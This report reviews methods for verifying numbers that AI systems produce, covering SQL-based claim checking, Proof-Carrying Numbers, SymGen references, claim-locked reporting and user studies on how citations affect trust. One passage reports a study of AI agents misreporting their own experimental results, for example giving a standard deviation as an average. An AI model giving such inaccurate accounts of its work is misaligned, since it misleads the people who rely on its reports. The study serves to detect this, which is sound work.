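The three models were much better at rejecting false claims than at accepting true ones. Errors in translating claims into queries probably explain much of this. A wrong query will usually return a result that differs from the number in the claim, so the model will label the claim contradicted. That verdict is correct for a false claim but wrong for a true one. Syntax was rarely the problem, since 93 percent of GPT-5 mini's queries and 99 percent of Haiku's ran successfully.

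They also gave a verdict on 22 to 33 percent of the claims the database couldn't settle. Several small open models made the opposite mistake. Qwen3 1.7B correctly labelled 98 percent of the undecidable claims, but only because it labelled nearly every claim undecidable.

ClaimDB may inherit errors from BIRD, whose reference queries contain many. Its test claims come from a part of BIRD that others had worked to clean up, but Jin and colleagues later found errors in 48 of 100 questions from that part. An example in the ClaimDB paper shows how a label can be wrong. The original question is about pupils in grades 1 to 12, but the claim marked as supported is about K-12 enrolment, which includes kindergarten. Whether the claim is true depends on which total the query used.

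A second large test uses official statistics. In *Frame-Guided Synthetic Claim Generation for Automatic Fact-Checking Using High-Volume Tabular Data*, Devasier, Putta and colleagues generated 78,503 claims in four languages from 434 OECD tables that average more than 500,000 rows each. In both benchmarks a program wrote the claims from the data, so the right table always exists, which a fact-checker can't count on.

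### How a correct calculation gives a wrong verdict

Theologitis and Suciu also tried Thucy on claims about crime in Seattle, using 1.5 million police records. Seattle's City Attorney had written that property and violent crime fell in 2024. Thucy found that property crimes rose from 40,951 to 41,220 and violent crimes from 5,435 to 5,477, and classified the claim as inaccurate. The researchers ran the query themselves and got the same numbers. But the increases are under 1 percent and the police update the data almost daily, so an earlier version might have shown a fall. For this reason, the verdict should include the date of the data.

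In a second example, news outlets reported that violent crime in "downtown" Seattle had dropped 36 percent between the summers of 2024 and 2025. The table shows how much the change in the number of incidents depends on the definition of downtown.

| Definition of downtown | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 0.5 km of the central library | 30 | 37 | +23% |
| Within 0.7 km | 112 | 87 | −22% |
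| Within 1.5 km | 302 | 289 | −4% |
| The police's M sector | 105 | 67 | −36% |

Thucy first defined downtown as a group of neighbourhoods, found no change near 36 percent, and marked the claim as inaccurate. The researchers later traced the story to a business association's page, which specified the M sector. When the claim used that wording, Thucy calculated a fall of 36.19 percent, rounded it to 36 and marked the claim as verified.

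The query in the first check also left out about half the records because they had no neighbourhood, and the verdict didn't show this. The researchers noticed only because they could inspect the SQL. The best verdict here would have been insufficient data, but Thucy can only rate a claim as verified, partly verified, partly inaccurate or inaccurate.

A claim can cite a correct figure but apply it too broadly. QuanTemp includes a claim that US families making $86,000 would see an average tax increase of $794 under a Republican plan. The evidence contains that figure, but it applies only to 8 million households, about 6.5 percent of the nearly 122 million in the bottom three-fifths by income. The fact-checkers ruled the claim false. A checker that only looked for $794 in the evidence would have approved it.

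Words such as "only" and "most" change the calculation in a similar way. Checking "Turnout rose in Northside" takes two cells. Checking "Turnout rose *only* in Northside" also takes the figures for every other district, and one missing district leaves the claim undecided. Checking "Turnout rose in *most* districts" takes a count of the rises and a count of all the districts. If 10 of 15 districts have reported and turnout rose in 6 of them, the claim isn't yet settled, because the final count could be as low as 6 of 15. A query that drops the missing districts would return 60 percent, which would wrongly count as support for the claim.

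Other claims pass a literal check but mislead. V and colleagues discuss a claim that the US immigration agency spends four times as much to detain a person for a year as a public school spends on a student. The ratio could be right, but the comparison implies that people are usually detained for a year, which they aren't. A checker also has to look up the usual length of detention, which isn't stated in the claim.

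### Turning documents into a database

Many claims have no table to check them against, only documents. In *Leveraging Low-Level Symbolic Competences for Unsupervised Grounding in Hallucination Detection* (September 2026), Vukovic, Lin and colleagues have a model build the table first. They use this method to find statements in a model's answer that its source documents don't support.

The model reads the documents and writes their contents into an SQL database, adding tables and columns as needed. It then queries the database for facts relevant to the answer, compares the results with its initial judgement from reading alone, and gives a verdict with an explanation. In one example, the answer stated that the passages didn't give the cost of adding a second floor to a house. The database contained a typical cost of $100 to $300 per square foot, so the method flagged the answer.

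The researchers tested several approaches with the same model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, so this is a cleaner comparison of reading and querying than the results on TabFact. The test used summaries, answers to questions, and texts written from data. Precision is the share of alarms that were right, and recall is the share of faulty texts the method caught.

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
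| Read the documents and judge | 48.2 | 95.4 | 61.6 |
| Extract simple pairs of names and values | 52.1 | 94.8 | 64.9 |
| Check the answer one statement at a time | 53.3 | 91.7 | 65.7 |
| Build and query a database | 61.7 | 88.9 | 71.3 |

With the database, the model was much less likely to raise a false alarm but missed a few more faulty texts. The advantage shrank to about two points for Qwen3 and one for Llama 3.3, and GPT-OSS 20B did no better with a database than without one. A detector that other researchers had trained specifically for this kind of task scored 78.0. The database method uses several times as many tokens as reading does.

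The database can also be incomplete. The researchers compared 150 of the databases with their documents and found that 22 had lost information. Only eight of those led to a wrong verdict, mostly because the model could still consult the original text in the last step. When the researchers based the verdict strictly on matching database entries, F1 fell to 39.7. If a fact is missing from a database built this way, the model may have failed to copy it, so its absence is weak evidence against a claim.

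### When half the alarms are false

Suppose a newspaper runs a checker on 1,000 numerical claims, of which 10 percent are false. The checker is right 90 percent of the time on both true and false claims.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| True claims | 90 | 810 | 900 |

It flags 180 claims, and half of them are true. The checker makes mistakes on a small share of the true claims, but there are nine times as many of those. In general, if a share *p* of the claims is false, and the checker flags a share *s* of the false claims and a share *f* of the true ones, then the share of alarms that are right is

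*ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

With *p* = 0.1, *s* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.1, the share of alarms that are right is 0.09 / 0.18, or 50 percent. If only 1 percent of the claims were false, about 8 percent of the alarms would be right. If 58 percent were false, as in QuanTemp, about 93 percent would be right. A checker that does well on claims that fact-checkers chose because they seemed doubtful can therefore raise mostly false alarms at a careful newspaper, where few claims are false.

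The checker is still useful to the newspaper. Of the 820 claims it passes, only 10 (1.2 percent) are false, compared with 10 percent before checking. An editor can review only the 180 flagged claims, as long as nobody treats a flag as proof of an error.

Real checkers may do worse than this example because they aren't equally accurate on true and false claims. On ClaimDB, GPT-5 mini caught 95 percent of the contradicted claims but labelled more than a fifth of the supported ones as contradicted. With the same error rates on the newspaper's 1,000 claims, it would flag about 95 false claims and about 200 true ones, so about two thirds of its flags would be wrong. Most newspaper claims are probably easier to check than ClaimDB's, which would lower that share.

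Making fewer mistakes on true claims would raise the share of correct alarms most. For 90 percent of the alarms to be right in the original example, the checker could wrongly flag only 10 of the 900 true claims, an accuracy of 98.9 percent on those claims. If it caught every false claim but still wrongly flagged as many true ones, the share of correct alarms would rise only from 50 to 53 percent.

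Checking the flagged claims a second time can also reduce false alarms. If a second checker were also right 90 percent of the time and its mistakes were independent of the first one's, it would keep 81 of the 90 correct alarms and only 9 of the false ones. But two models that query the same table with the same mistaken definition of "downtown" aren't independent, and would usually raise the same false alarm.

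## Carrying the retrieved number unchanged into the answer

Even when a query returns the right number, the user can still read a wrong one, because in most systems a language model generates the digits again when it writes the final sentence, and nothing guarantees that it copies them correctly. *Verbatim Data Transcription Failures in LLM Code Generation* (2026) makes the same point about models that copy data into program code, where long outputs make exact copying even less certain.

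### What can change on the way to the sentence

The World Bank's data service returns Philippine growth in 2024 as 5.69201612823412 percent. Few readers want that many digits, so the model has to shorten the number. Rounding to one decimal gives 5.7, but truncating gives 5.6, which is also the outdated first-release figure.

In the World Bank blog post *Strengthening governance and trust in AI-based data dissemination with Proof-Carrying Numbers*, Aivin Solatorio adds that models merge figures for separate groups and restate statistics in ways that alter their meaning. A model may also replace a figure in the source with its own. Solatorio cites a study in which researchers altered a drug dosage in the text they supplied, and a model sometimes "corrected" it to a different value.

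Unit changes can cause much larger errors. In *Same Quantity, Different Answer* (2026), the model Mistral Small 4 got 301 of 1,000 unit conversions wrong, and 265 of the wrong answers were off by a factor of exactly 10, 100 or 1,000. The test used only a few kinds of question, and the other models' results don't show that models generally make this error.

Current models rarely miscopy digits. In *NumTrace*, Zhu, White and colleagues (2026) gave three models 540 questions about US company filings. A program checked whether the digits and arithmetic of each number in the answers matched the cited source. It separately checked whether the number referred to the company, measure, period, unit and scope that the answer gave.

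| Model | Digits match | Meaning matches | Digits match but meaning doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 99.0% | 93.8% | 6.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 98.8% | 94.7% | 5.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 95.2% | 84.6% | 14.9% |

In one case, GPT-6 Astra reported that the Point72 group held 256 shares in a games company. The filing lists 256 as the holding of one firm in the group, while the whole group held 2,854,645. In another case, Claude turned $542 into "$0.54 million". The program counted those digits as matching because it ignores factors of a thousand, so some unit errors don't show up in the first column.

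These models searched text rather than a database, so some of the errors came from choosing the wrong number. The program also couldn't score 37 percent of the numbers Claude wrote, compared with 4 percent for GPT-6 Astra. But the pattern fits the DataGemma test, in which Gemini copied figures far more reliably than it drew conclusions from them. A remedy that only keeps the digits unchanged therefore doesn't prevent the more common error.

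### Writing a reference instead of a number

One way to prevent copying errors is to stop the model from writing the digits at all. Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Verifiable Text Generation with Symbolic References*, propose a method called SymGen, in which the model writes the name of a data field wherever a value should go. Suppose a query returns this:

```json
{"country": "Philippines", "growth_2023": 5.5, "growth_2024": 5.7}
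```

The model then writes:

```
The economy of the {{ country }} grew by {{ growth_2024 }} percent
in 2024, up from {{ growth_2023 }} percent the year before.
```

Ordinary software replaces each reference with the stored value and can link the displayed number to its field. If the model refers to a field that doesn't exist, the software prints "undefined", which a reader will notice.

The model can write the references directly, or write normal text first and then convert it. The second way takes about twice as many tokens, and GPT-3.5 couldn't do it reliably. In tests on biographies and basketball reports, at most 4 percent of texts contained a reference that failed.

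In 20 basketball reports, 99.8 percent of the references that GPT-3.5 did write were correct, as were 99.5 percent of GPT-4's. When the researchers instead added references afterwards, by searching each finished text for values that appear in the data, only 35 and 46 percent were correct, because many players in a game have the same number of points or rebounds.

The 99 percent figures don't measure how many numbers had a reference, though. A SymGen model can still write digits as plain text, and nothing ensures that those digits match the data.

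A reference can also contain a calculation. Here is the change in growth between the two years:

```
{{ (growth_2024 - growth_2023) | round(1) }}
```

This prints 0.2. Without the rounding, it would print 0.20000000000000018 because of how computers store decimals. On 200 arithmetic problems with large numbers, GPT-4 got 75 percent right this way, compared with 64 percent when it worked through the steps in words. However, if the formula is wrong, the software will still calculate it exactly.

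Torroba Hennigen and colleagues acknowledge that the text around a correct reference may be false. If the model writes that the economy "shrank by" the value of growth_2024, SymGen will print "shrank by 5.7".

### How Proof-Carrying Numbers works

Solatorio's protocol, Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN), lets the model write the digits but has other software check them before it displays the answer. The database first returns a list of *claims*, each with this format:

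```
⟨claim_id, indicator, entity, time, v*, u, m⟩
⟨"clm_7ef6", GDP growth, PHL, 2024, 5.7, %, m⟩
```

Here *v\** is the value, *u* is the unit and *m* holds other details, such as the dataset's version. A claim is thus a statistical record with an identifier added. The model has instructions to put every number it takes from the data inside a tag with that identifier:

```html
Growth in 2024 was <claim id="clm_7ef6">5.7</claim> percent.
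```

The display software looks up the claim and compares its value with the number in the tag, *v̂*, after converting *v̂* to the claim's unit. There are four matching rules:

| Rule | The number passes if | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | v̂ = v* | 5.7 for 5.7 |
| Rounded to *d* decimals | round_d(v̂) = round_d(v*) | 5.7 for 5.692, if *d* = 1 |
| Alias | v̂ × s = v* for an approved multiplier *s* | "542 thousand" for 542,000 |
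| Tolerance | v̂ is within max(δ, ρ × abs(v*)) of v*, and the text has a word such as "about" | "about 5.8" for 5.7, if δ = 0.1 |

In the last rule, *δ* is a fixed margin and *ρ* is a margin proportional to the value. A *policy* lists the rules that apply, and a number needs to satisfy only one of them. For example, a hospital could require exact doses, while a statistical agency might allow growth rates with one decimal place.

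The user then sees each number in one of three states. A *verified* number has a tag and passes, so the software puts a tick beside it with details of its source. A *flagged* number has a tag but fails, so it appears with a warning. A *bare* number has no tag and appears unmarked.

Solatorio proves several guarantees, most of which follow directly from this design. A number gets a tick only if it matches a claim under the policy, and a correctly tagged number that matches always gets one. All other numbers stay unverified by default. Tightening the policy can remove ticks but never add them. The model can't mark a number as verified by typing a tick, because the software works out each number's status from the claims and ignores symbols in the text. Data providers can also sign their claims cryptographically so that the software can detect tampering.

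The first guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because the theorem requires only that the number match *some* claim. If the system had retrieved growth rates for 200 countries, almost any believable figure would match one of them. The paper's sample code avoids this by comparing the number only with the claim identified in its tag.

### What a tick can miss

The paper opens with 6 percent as an example of a wrong figure for Philippine growth, but its worked example later verifies 6 against 5.7 under a policy that allows whole-number rounding. The bigger problem is that the rule rounds both the claimed number and the record before comparing them. With whole-number rounding, any claim from 5.5 to just under 6.5 passes, so the rule would verify an invented 6.3 and, like a fixed margin, can hide a wrong year or version. Allowing one decimal is much safer, but a record of 5.692 would still verify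 "5.74", whose last digit has no source. Rounding only the record would prevent this.

The exact rule has the opposite fault, since it flags correct figures that have been rounded. In the paper's demonstration, the record was 5.69201612823412, the model wrote 5.69, and the software flagged it. A user who often sees warnings on correct figures may start to ignore the warnings.

The alias rule is too strict about rounding and too loose about scale words. The paper's sample prompt gives Philippine GDP in 2020 as 361,751,145,451.597 dollars, and "361.75 billion" fails because multiplying it out must give the exact figure. But the formula doesn't require the word "thousand" to appear, so unless a developer adds that check, a plain "542" could be accepted as 542,000.

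It also matters who sets the policy. In the paper's format, a tag can specify its own policy, which could let the model choose how strictly the software checks its number. In the World Bank's blog post, the policy comes with the data, which is safer because the agency that publishes a figure knows how much rounding is acceptable.

Even a perfect matching rule would leave this sentence with a tick:

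```html
Inflation in 2024 was <claim id="clm_7ef6">5.7</claim> percent.
```

The claim is about GDP growth, but the software compares only the number with the record, not the rest of the sentence. It would also verify 5.7 in a sentence about Viet Nam or about a fall in output. In a milder case from the paper's demonstration, the model wrote that growth in 2024 "is projected to be 5.69%", although nothing in the data it received marked the value as a projection. Under a policy that allowed two decimals, the software would have ticked that number. It would also have ticked GPT-6 Astra's 256 shares if the tag named the record for the one firm.

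A tick rules out a miscopied number, within the limits of the policy, but Solatorio warns that users may take it as a guarantee of the whole answer. The World Bank's own documentation encourages that belief. *Data AI Chatbot*, its guide to a chatbot that offers PCN as an option, promises "No more guessing whether a statistic is 'real.'"

### Numbers without a tag

The same guide says "unverified" means the model answered without grounding. That isn't always true, because a model can copy a figure correctly from the database but omit the tag. The copied figure then looks the same on the screen as an invented one.

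PCN's usefulness therefore depends on how often models attach the tags, and there is very little evidence about that. Solatorio reports only that early experiments gave "reasonable recall" with prompting or light training, without any figures, and neither the World Bank's project page nor the Solatorio code repository provides them. SymGen's 99 percent measures whether references are correct, not whether every number has one. A useful test would report the share of numbers taken from the database that have the right tag, separately for short answers and long reports.

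The check also doesn't cover calculated figures. If the model subtracts 5.5 from 5.7 and writes that growth rose by 0.2 points, neither of the claims that supplied those figures contains 0.2. A tag naming either claim will fail, and without a tag the number goes unverified. Solatorio leaves ratios and sums to future work, which would check the formula as well as its inputs.

Until then, the database side can do the calculation and give the result its own claim. The World Bank's *Data360 MCP* describes a server with tools that already summarise a series, rank countries and compare them. If each result had an identifier, PCN could check a ranking the same way as a single growth rate. But somebody has to build a tool for every kind of calculation users are likely to need.

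### Fixing the whole statement in advance

SymGen and PCN both let the model decide what to write about each number. *Provenance Before Prose* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a method, *claim-locked reporting*, that removes this choice. Software turns finished statistical results into a list of permitted statements, each of which fixes the source, the numbers, the direction of the effect and how strongly the report may word the claim. Software also prints the numbers and directions, and the model writes only the text that connects them.

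One of their examples shows why the numbers alone aren't enough. Researchers analyzing brain scans found 10,041 connections that differed between obese people and people of normal weight. After they adjusted for body mass index, which they had used to define the two groups, only 8 remained. A report that gave only the first figure would be numerically exact but badly misleading. The locked statement contains both figures and rules out the phrase "independent obesity effect".

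Fan and colleagues compared locked statements with a template in which software also printed the numbers but the model selected them. They generated reports repeatedly from the same brain data and measured how much the numbers overlapped. The overlap was 98.5 percent with locked statements, 61.1 percent with the template and 32.3 percent when the model wrote freely. Overlap measures only consistency, so it doesn't show whether the reports were correct.

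A second test came closer to measuring accuracy. Reviewers read 120 clinical trial reports per method and checked whether each gave the correct direction of the result. Among reports with a clear direction, the template reversed it in 14.3 percent and free writing in 12.0 percent. The locked reports never reversed it, partly because the software received the correct direction as a label and printed it. The template's result is more surprising, because having software print the numbers did not keep "increased" from becoming "decreased".

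This approach is less flexible because someone has to define the permitted statements for each subject, and the report can't include a finding that isn't on the list. It suits a monthly inflation bulletin much better than a chatbot that takes any question.

### Checking after the answer is written

A program can also check a finished text, even when the system that wrote it attached no tags. The obvious check is to look for each number in the sources. *Nomad* (2026) uses this kind of check, extracting all the numbers from a report and from the sources it cites.

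Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) show in *Beyond fabrication* how little such a check can establish. They studied papers in which AI agents reported their own experiments, and checked 211 of the results against the agents' files. Of the 53 results that lacked support, six had no source in the files. The other 47 did appear there, but as something else, such as a different experiment's result or a standard deviation that the paper presented as an average.

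They built a stricter checker that compares the words around a number with the name of each matching entry in the files. It accepts the number only if enough words agree and the true value fits better than ten slightly altered values. For example, it accepted an entropy of 0.8749 because a file contained 0.87487 under the name "half_chain_entropy_bits". It rejected a result of 0.1000, which matched 24 entries, because the best match was a setting, not a result.

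The table compares four methods on 129 results that the researchers hadn't used to tune any of them. The files supported 94 of the results but not the other 35.

| Method | Supported results accepted | Unsupported results accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Number appears anywhere | 94 of 94 | 33 of 35 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 judges the evidence | 91 of 94 | 11 of 35 |
| Strict checker | 51 of 94 | 6 of 35 |
| Both Claude and the strict checker accept | 51 of 94 | 1 of 35 |

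The strict checker is reliable, but it accepts few results. Alfaqeeh and colleagues estimate that it can certify only 23 percent of results, after correcting for a sample that contained a larger share of accepted results than a typical paper would. Most of the results it didn't accept were supported (57 percent in one sample and 72 percent in another), so a missing certificate usually doesn't indicate an error.

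Asking a model to check and rewrite its own draft takes more time and computation than locking statements, and may work less well. In the brain-scan test, Fan and colleagues found that it took a median of 295 seconds per report, compared with 77 for locked statements, and used about four times as many tokens. In the clinical-trial test, the model still reversed the direction of 10.1 percent of results with this method.

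Display-time checks are easier because the tag identifies the record, so the software doesn't have to search thousands of entries for it. But they can verify only the numbers that the model tagged, and the share of those is unknown. A later check can cover the rest. It would be most useful on the bare numbers in a PCN answer, where it could recover correct figures that the model didn't tag. Catching a wrong sentence around a verified number requires a different check, which compares the indicator, place and period in the sentence with those in the record.

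## Whether showing the source helps people judge a number

Software can check a number's digits, but a person still has to decide whether to believe and use it. Showing the source beside the number gives readers something to check, but it can also make the number look more reliable to readers who don't check.

### What an answer can show

Suppose a system averages two regions' unemployment rates without weighting them, as in the earlier example, and answers 7 percent instead of 4.6 percent. The table lists what the system could show beside its answer, from least to most detail.

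| What the answer shows | In this example | Faults it could reveal | Who could notice them |
|---|---|---|---|
| A link | The statistics office's website | An invented number | Someone with time to search the site |
| The dataset's name and version | "Regional labour force survey, 2025" | An old release, or data on the wrong subject | Someone who knows which dataset to expect |
| The rows | Region A, 4.0; region B, 10.0 | The wrong place, year, unit or indicator | Most readers, if the labels are clear |
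| The query in SQL | `AVG(unemployment_rate)` | A missing filter, repeated rows or a wrong denominator | Someone who reads SQL and knows the tables |
| The query in plain words | "The simple average of the regions' rates" | A wrong way of combining the data | Someone who knows the regions differ in size |
| The full calculation | (4.0 + 10.0) / 2 = 7.0, beside each region's labour force | Double counting, missing weights or wrong arithmetic | Anyone who can follow the arithmetic |

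The link helps only readers who can find the national rate on the office's website, and they didn't need the system. The rows show that both inputs are real, which might even reassure a reader who doesn't think about how to combine them. Readers can see the mistake only if they are shown the query and the calculation.

More detail isn't always more useful. Hardly anyone will read the 500 rows behind a total for 500 clinics, so a row count and a short description of the filter would probably help more. SQL is compact and exact, but it helps only people who can read it. Theologitis and Suciu read their system's SQL and noticed that the system had left out about half of Seattle's crime records.

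More people can understand a plain-language description than a query, but they have to trust that the two match. If a language model writes the description, it may describe what the user asked for instead of what the query does. For example, it might write "total hospital beds" beside a query that counts some hospitals three times. Software that translates each part of the query with a fixed template avoids this problem.

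None of these displays shows whether the source itself is right. A row from StateGlobe, the website of invented statistics, would look as tidy as a row from a statistics office. The publisher's name is the most useful detail in that case, so an answer that shows the calculation should still show the source.

### Two rates instead of one

Calibrated trust requires people to accept a high share of right answers and a low share of wrong ones. The difference between these shares measures *discrimination*, which here means how well people tell right answers from wrong ones.

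This table uses invented figures to show why a study needs both rates. The last column assumes that half the answers are right.

| Display | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference | All answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No source | 70% | 50% | 20 points | 60% |
| Label A | 80% | 60% | 20 points | 70% |
| Label B | 80% | 30% | 50 points | 55% |

Label A raises trust by 10 points without helping people tell right answers from wrong ones. Label B is much better because people accept more of the right answers and fewer of the wrong ones. But a study that measured only average trust would rank label A first, no source second, and label B last.

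Label A isn't necessarily harmful. If 900 of 1,000 answers were right, it would lead people to accept 90 more right answers and 10 more wrong ones. This helps overall unless accepting a wrong number does more than nine times as much harm as rejecting a right one. The benefit comes entirely from the system's accuracy, so if half of the answers were wrong, label A would add as many mistakes as it removed.

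### Links and ratings of trust

The largest of the experiments discussed here measured only trust. In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) showed 4,927 US adults answers taken from Google's AI search summaries. The nine questions included whether more gun control would reduce crime. One group of 785 saw the answers with links to sources, and another of 814 saw the same text without links. Participants rated how accurate, believable, unbiased, complete and trustworthy each answer was, and the researchers averaged the five ratings into one score from 1 to 7.

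Links raised the score by 0.09 points. The effect is probably real, since repeatedly reshuffling people among the groups produced one this large only about 3 percent of the time. But it is small compared with the variation in individual scores, which was typically more than a point.

Li and Aral then tested whether the links had to work. For seven of the questions, they made a second version of the answer with one link replaced. The new link was broken in five cases and led to an irrelevant page in two. Each participant in the group with links saw three of these altered answers. Trust was 0.02 points lower for the altered answers, a difference small enough that it could be due to chance.

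This suggests that people respond more to the presence of links than to their content. However, each altered answer had only one bad link, so a reader who clicked a different one would have found nothing wrong. The text of the answers also stayed the same, so the test doesn't show whether links make people accept false statements.

Two of Google's original summaries were wrong before the researchers changed anything. One, about how governments fight *inflation*, included policies for fighting *deflation* and cited an article called "7 Ways Governments Fight Deflation". Links significantly raised trust in that answer. The other gave the wrong age range for a vaccine, and links had no significant effect on trust in it. Two answers can't establish a pattern, but the first shows that a link can raise trust in an answer even when the source's title points to the mistake.

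Another group saw coloured highlights in place of links. Green meant Google had found similar content on the web, and orange meant it had found conflicting content or none. The highlights lowered trust by 0.16 points on average. Trust was 0.34 points lower when an answer had only orange highlights than when it had both colours.

Some of that loss of trust may have been justified, since the researchers used orange to mark statements for which they had found conflicting evidence. But links raise trust slightly and warnings lower it more, so a company that wants people to trust its product has a reason to prefer links. The same incentive applies to software that puts a tick beside verified numbers and a warning beside others.

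In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (2025), Ding, Facciani and colleagues let 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions of their own. GPT-4 wrote the answers, and each participant saw them with no citations, one or five. Some participants got relevant citations, while others got citations the software picked at random from those for earlier participants' questions. Average trust on a scale from 1 to 10 was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five could easily be due to chance.

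The software took GPT-4's finished answer, searched Google for related pages, and attached the top results as citations. GPT-4 hadn't used those pages to write the answer, so even the relevant ones didn't show where the answer came from. Participants couldn't tell, because a page found afterwards looks the same as one the model had used.

Ding and colleagues conclude that citations increased trust even when they were random, but their evidence for this is weak. In their statistical model, citations raised trust by 0.39 points, and making them random lowered it by 0.27. This implies that random citations raised trust by about 0.13 points compared with no citations, but the researchers didn't test this difference across all answers. They also analysed about 3,000 ratings as if each came from a different person, although each participant gave about ten, which makes all the differences look more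 certain than they are.

The study provides better evidence about how often people check citations. The software recorded a check whenever someone moved the mouse over a citation to see its web address. Participants did this for 193 of 1,976 answers with citations, or 9.8 percent, and may have opened the page even less often. More than half of the participants who were shown citations never checked any.

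Participants gave lower ratings to the answers they checked. Doubtful people may check more, or what they saw may have made them doubtful, and the study can't show which. But finding a random citation didn't noticeably lower people's trust in the chatbot's later answers, which suggests that many either didn't recognise the problem or didn't mind it.

### Accepting right and wrong answers

Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, measured both rates that calibrated trust requires. They gave 308 US adults eight factual questions, each with two possible answers and a response from an invented AI system called Theta. One question was whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Theta was right half the time, though participants didn't know this. Its responses came with or without an explanation, and with or without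 links to three sources.

The table shows how often participants gave the same answer as Theta.

| What Theta showed | When Theta was right | When Theta was wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 points |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 points |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | +5.2 points |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | +3.0 points |

When people saw only Theta's answer, they agreed with it more often when it was wrong than when it was right. This is mainly because Kim and colleagues chose questions that fewer than half of the people in an earlier trial could answer, so the wrong answer usually seemed more likely. Someone who ignored Theta completely would still have agreed with many of its wrong answers.

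The changes between rows are therefore more informative than the percentages. Showing sources raised agreement with right answers by 6 points and lowered agreement with wrong ones by 10. This improved calibration, and the effect was much larger than the small changes in trust ratings might suggest. Explanations raised agreement with both kinds of answer, much like label A in the invented example, though the gain was larger for right answers.

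The sources helped partly because they were real, relevant and mostly accurate, so when Theta was wrong, a reader who opened one could find the right answer. A link to a page with the same false number would instead confirm the mistake for a reader who checked it.

Most participants (189 of 308) never clicked on a source, and participants clicked on at least one in only 26 percent of the cases where sources were available. When Theta was wrong, those who clicked gave the right answer only 37 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent for those who had sources but didn't click and about 20 percent when there were no sources. Participants chose for themselves whether to click, so the gap between those who clicked and those who didn't may partly reflect who was more careful.

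Sources also made people more confident when Theta was wrong. Without an explanation, their confidence in their own answers rose from 4.9 to 5.4 on a scale from 1 to 7. Sources reduced the number of mistakes, but people who still made them may have been more confident in their wrong answers.

In comments after the experiment, 29 participants wrote that they had disagreed with Theta when it gave no sources. This didn't help them judge its answers, because Theta was as likely to be right without sources as with them, though the approach might be sensible with some systems. Readers could similarly reject correct figures because they lack a verification tick.

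### Showing the numbers behind an answer

Three of Theta's wrong explanations contradicted themselves, two of them with numbers. On the question about Brazil, Theta answered that more than two thirds of South Americans live there, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes Brazil's share just under half. On another question, Theta answered that skin contains a higher percentage of water than lungs, then gave 64 percent for skin and 83 percent for lungs.

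Participants agreed with these contradictory explanations 69.7 percent of the time, compared with 83.3 percent for consistent but wrong explanations. Several mentioned the Brazil answer afterwards, and one worked out that two thirds would be about 66 percent, while the real share was closer to 50. This supports showing the inputs to a calculation, because readers can then catch the error without clicking on anything.

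The comparison isn't a clean experiment, because the contradictory and consistent explanations belonged to different questions. The benefit was also limited, since about 70 percent of people accepted an answer that its own explanation disproved. Showing a calculation therefore doesn't guarantee that readers will follow it. A system could do this simple arithmetic itself and warn the reader when the result conflicts with the answer.

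### The best display depends on the system's accuracy

When Theta was right half of the time, people gave slightly more correct answers with sources alone (52.6 percent) than with both sources and an explanation (51.5 percent). If people's agreement rates stayed the same with a system that was right 90 percent of the time, they would answer correctly 69 percent of the time with sources alone and 74 percent with both. The two displays would produce the same share of correct answers if the system were right about 57 percent of the time.

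Explanations are therefore useful when the system is usually right, because they mainly make people follow it. This calculation treats all mistakes as equally bad. An analyst for whom using a wrong number is much worse than rejecting a right one might still prefer sources alone. People would probably also change their behaviour as they learned how accurate the system was.

### Checking numbers faster

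Source links can also save time for people who have already decided to check. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues tested this with SymGen, their method for linking each number in a text to the data field it came from. They asked 60 people to compare summaries of basketball games with tables of statistics and decide whether each summary contained an error. Each person checked two summaries without links and two with links, which showed a number's source field when the mouse moved over it.

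The researchers planted errors by replacing one reference with another whose value was at most two units away, so a player's 30 points might become 28. These errors are hard to spot because the wrong number is just as plausible. The link could still show that the number came from the wrong field.

With the links, people took 20 percent less time, rated the task 14 percent easier, and were 5 percent more confident in their decisions. But they were just as likely to find the errors without the links, so the extra confidence isn't a good sign by itself.

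The result is still valuable for an organisation that has to check every number before publication. If an editor spends five hours checking a report, a 20 percent saving is an hour. But everyone in this experiment was told to look for errors and received a bonus for correct decisions, so the experiment doesn't show how many ordinary readers would use the links.

### Finding errors in database queries

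A query can reveal faults that a link to the data cannot, but only to a reader who understands the query. *DIY*, short for "Debug-It-Yourself", describes a tool that tries to help people who don't know SQL check queries. The tool shows how words in the question match parts of the query, explains the query, and runs it on a small sample of relevant data. A user can then work out the answer for the sample by hand and compare it with the system's.

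This could work well for the query that returned 700 hospital beds instead of 300, because anyone can add up the beds of two hospitals by hand. But some mistakes may not show up in a small sample, such as one that changes the total only when two hospitals are the same size. The tool's developers studied it with 12 users, which is enough to learn how people work with it but too few to measure how many more errors they find with it.

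Ning, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study of Model Errors and User Error Discovery and Repair*, compared a version of this tool with one that drew the query as a diagram and another that let users correct the query in conversation. They gave 26 participants 45 minutes to repair as many faulty SQL queries as they could. Nine participants had little or no experience with SQL, ten knew the basics and seven were experienced. They completed 22 tasks each on average.

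| Help available | Queries repaired correctly | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| None, apart from the query and its result | 55% | 110 seconds |
| Step-by-step explanation | 56% | 111 seconds |
| Diagram | 60% | 116 seconds |
| Conversation | 53% | 129 seconds |

The differences in accuracy could easily be due to chance. But with roughly 140 tasks in each row, the study could also have missed a real improvement of about 10 points.

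The comparison may also have been biased against the tools. When participants didn't use their tool, the researchers counted the task as one without help. People would be most likely to skip the tool when the error was obvious, so easy repairs may have raised the no-help score in the first row.

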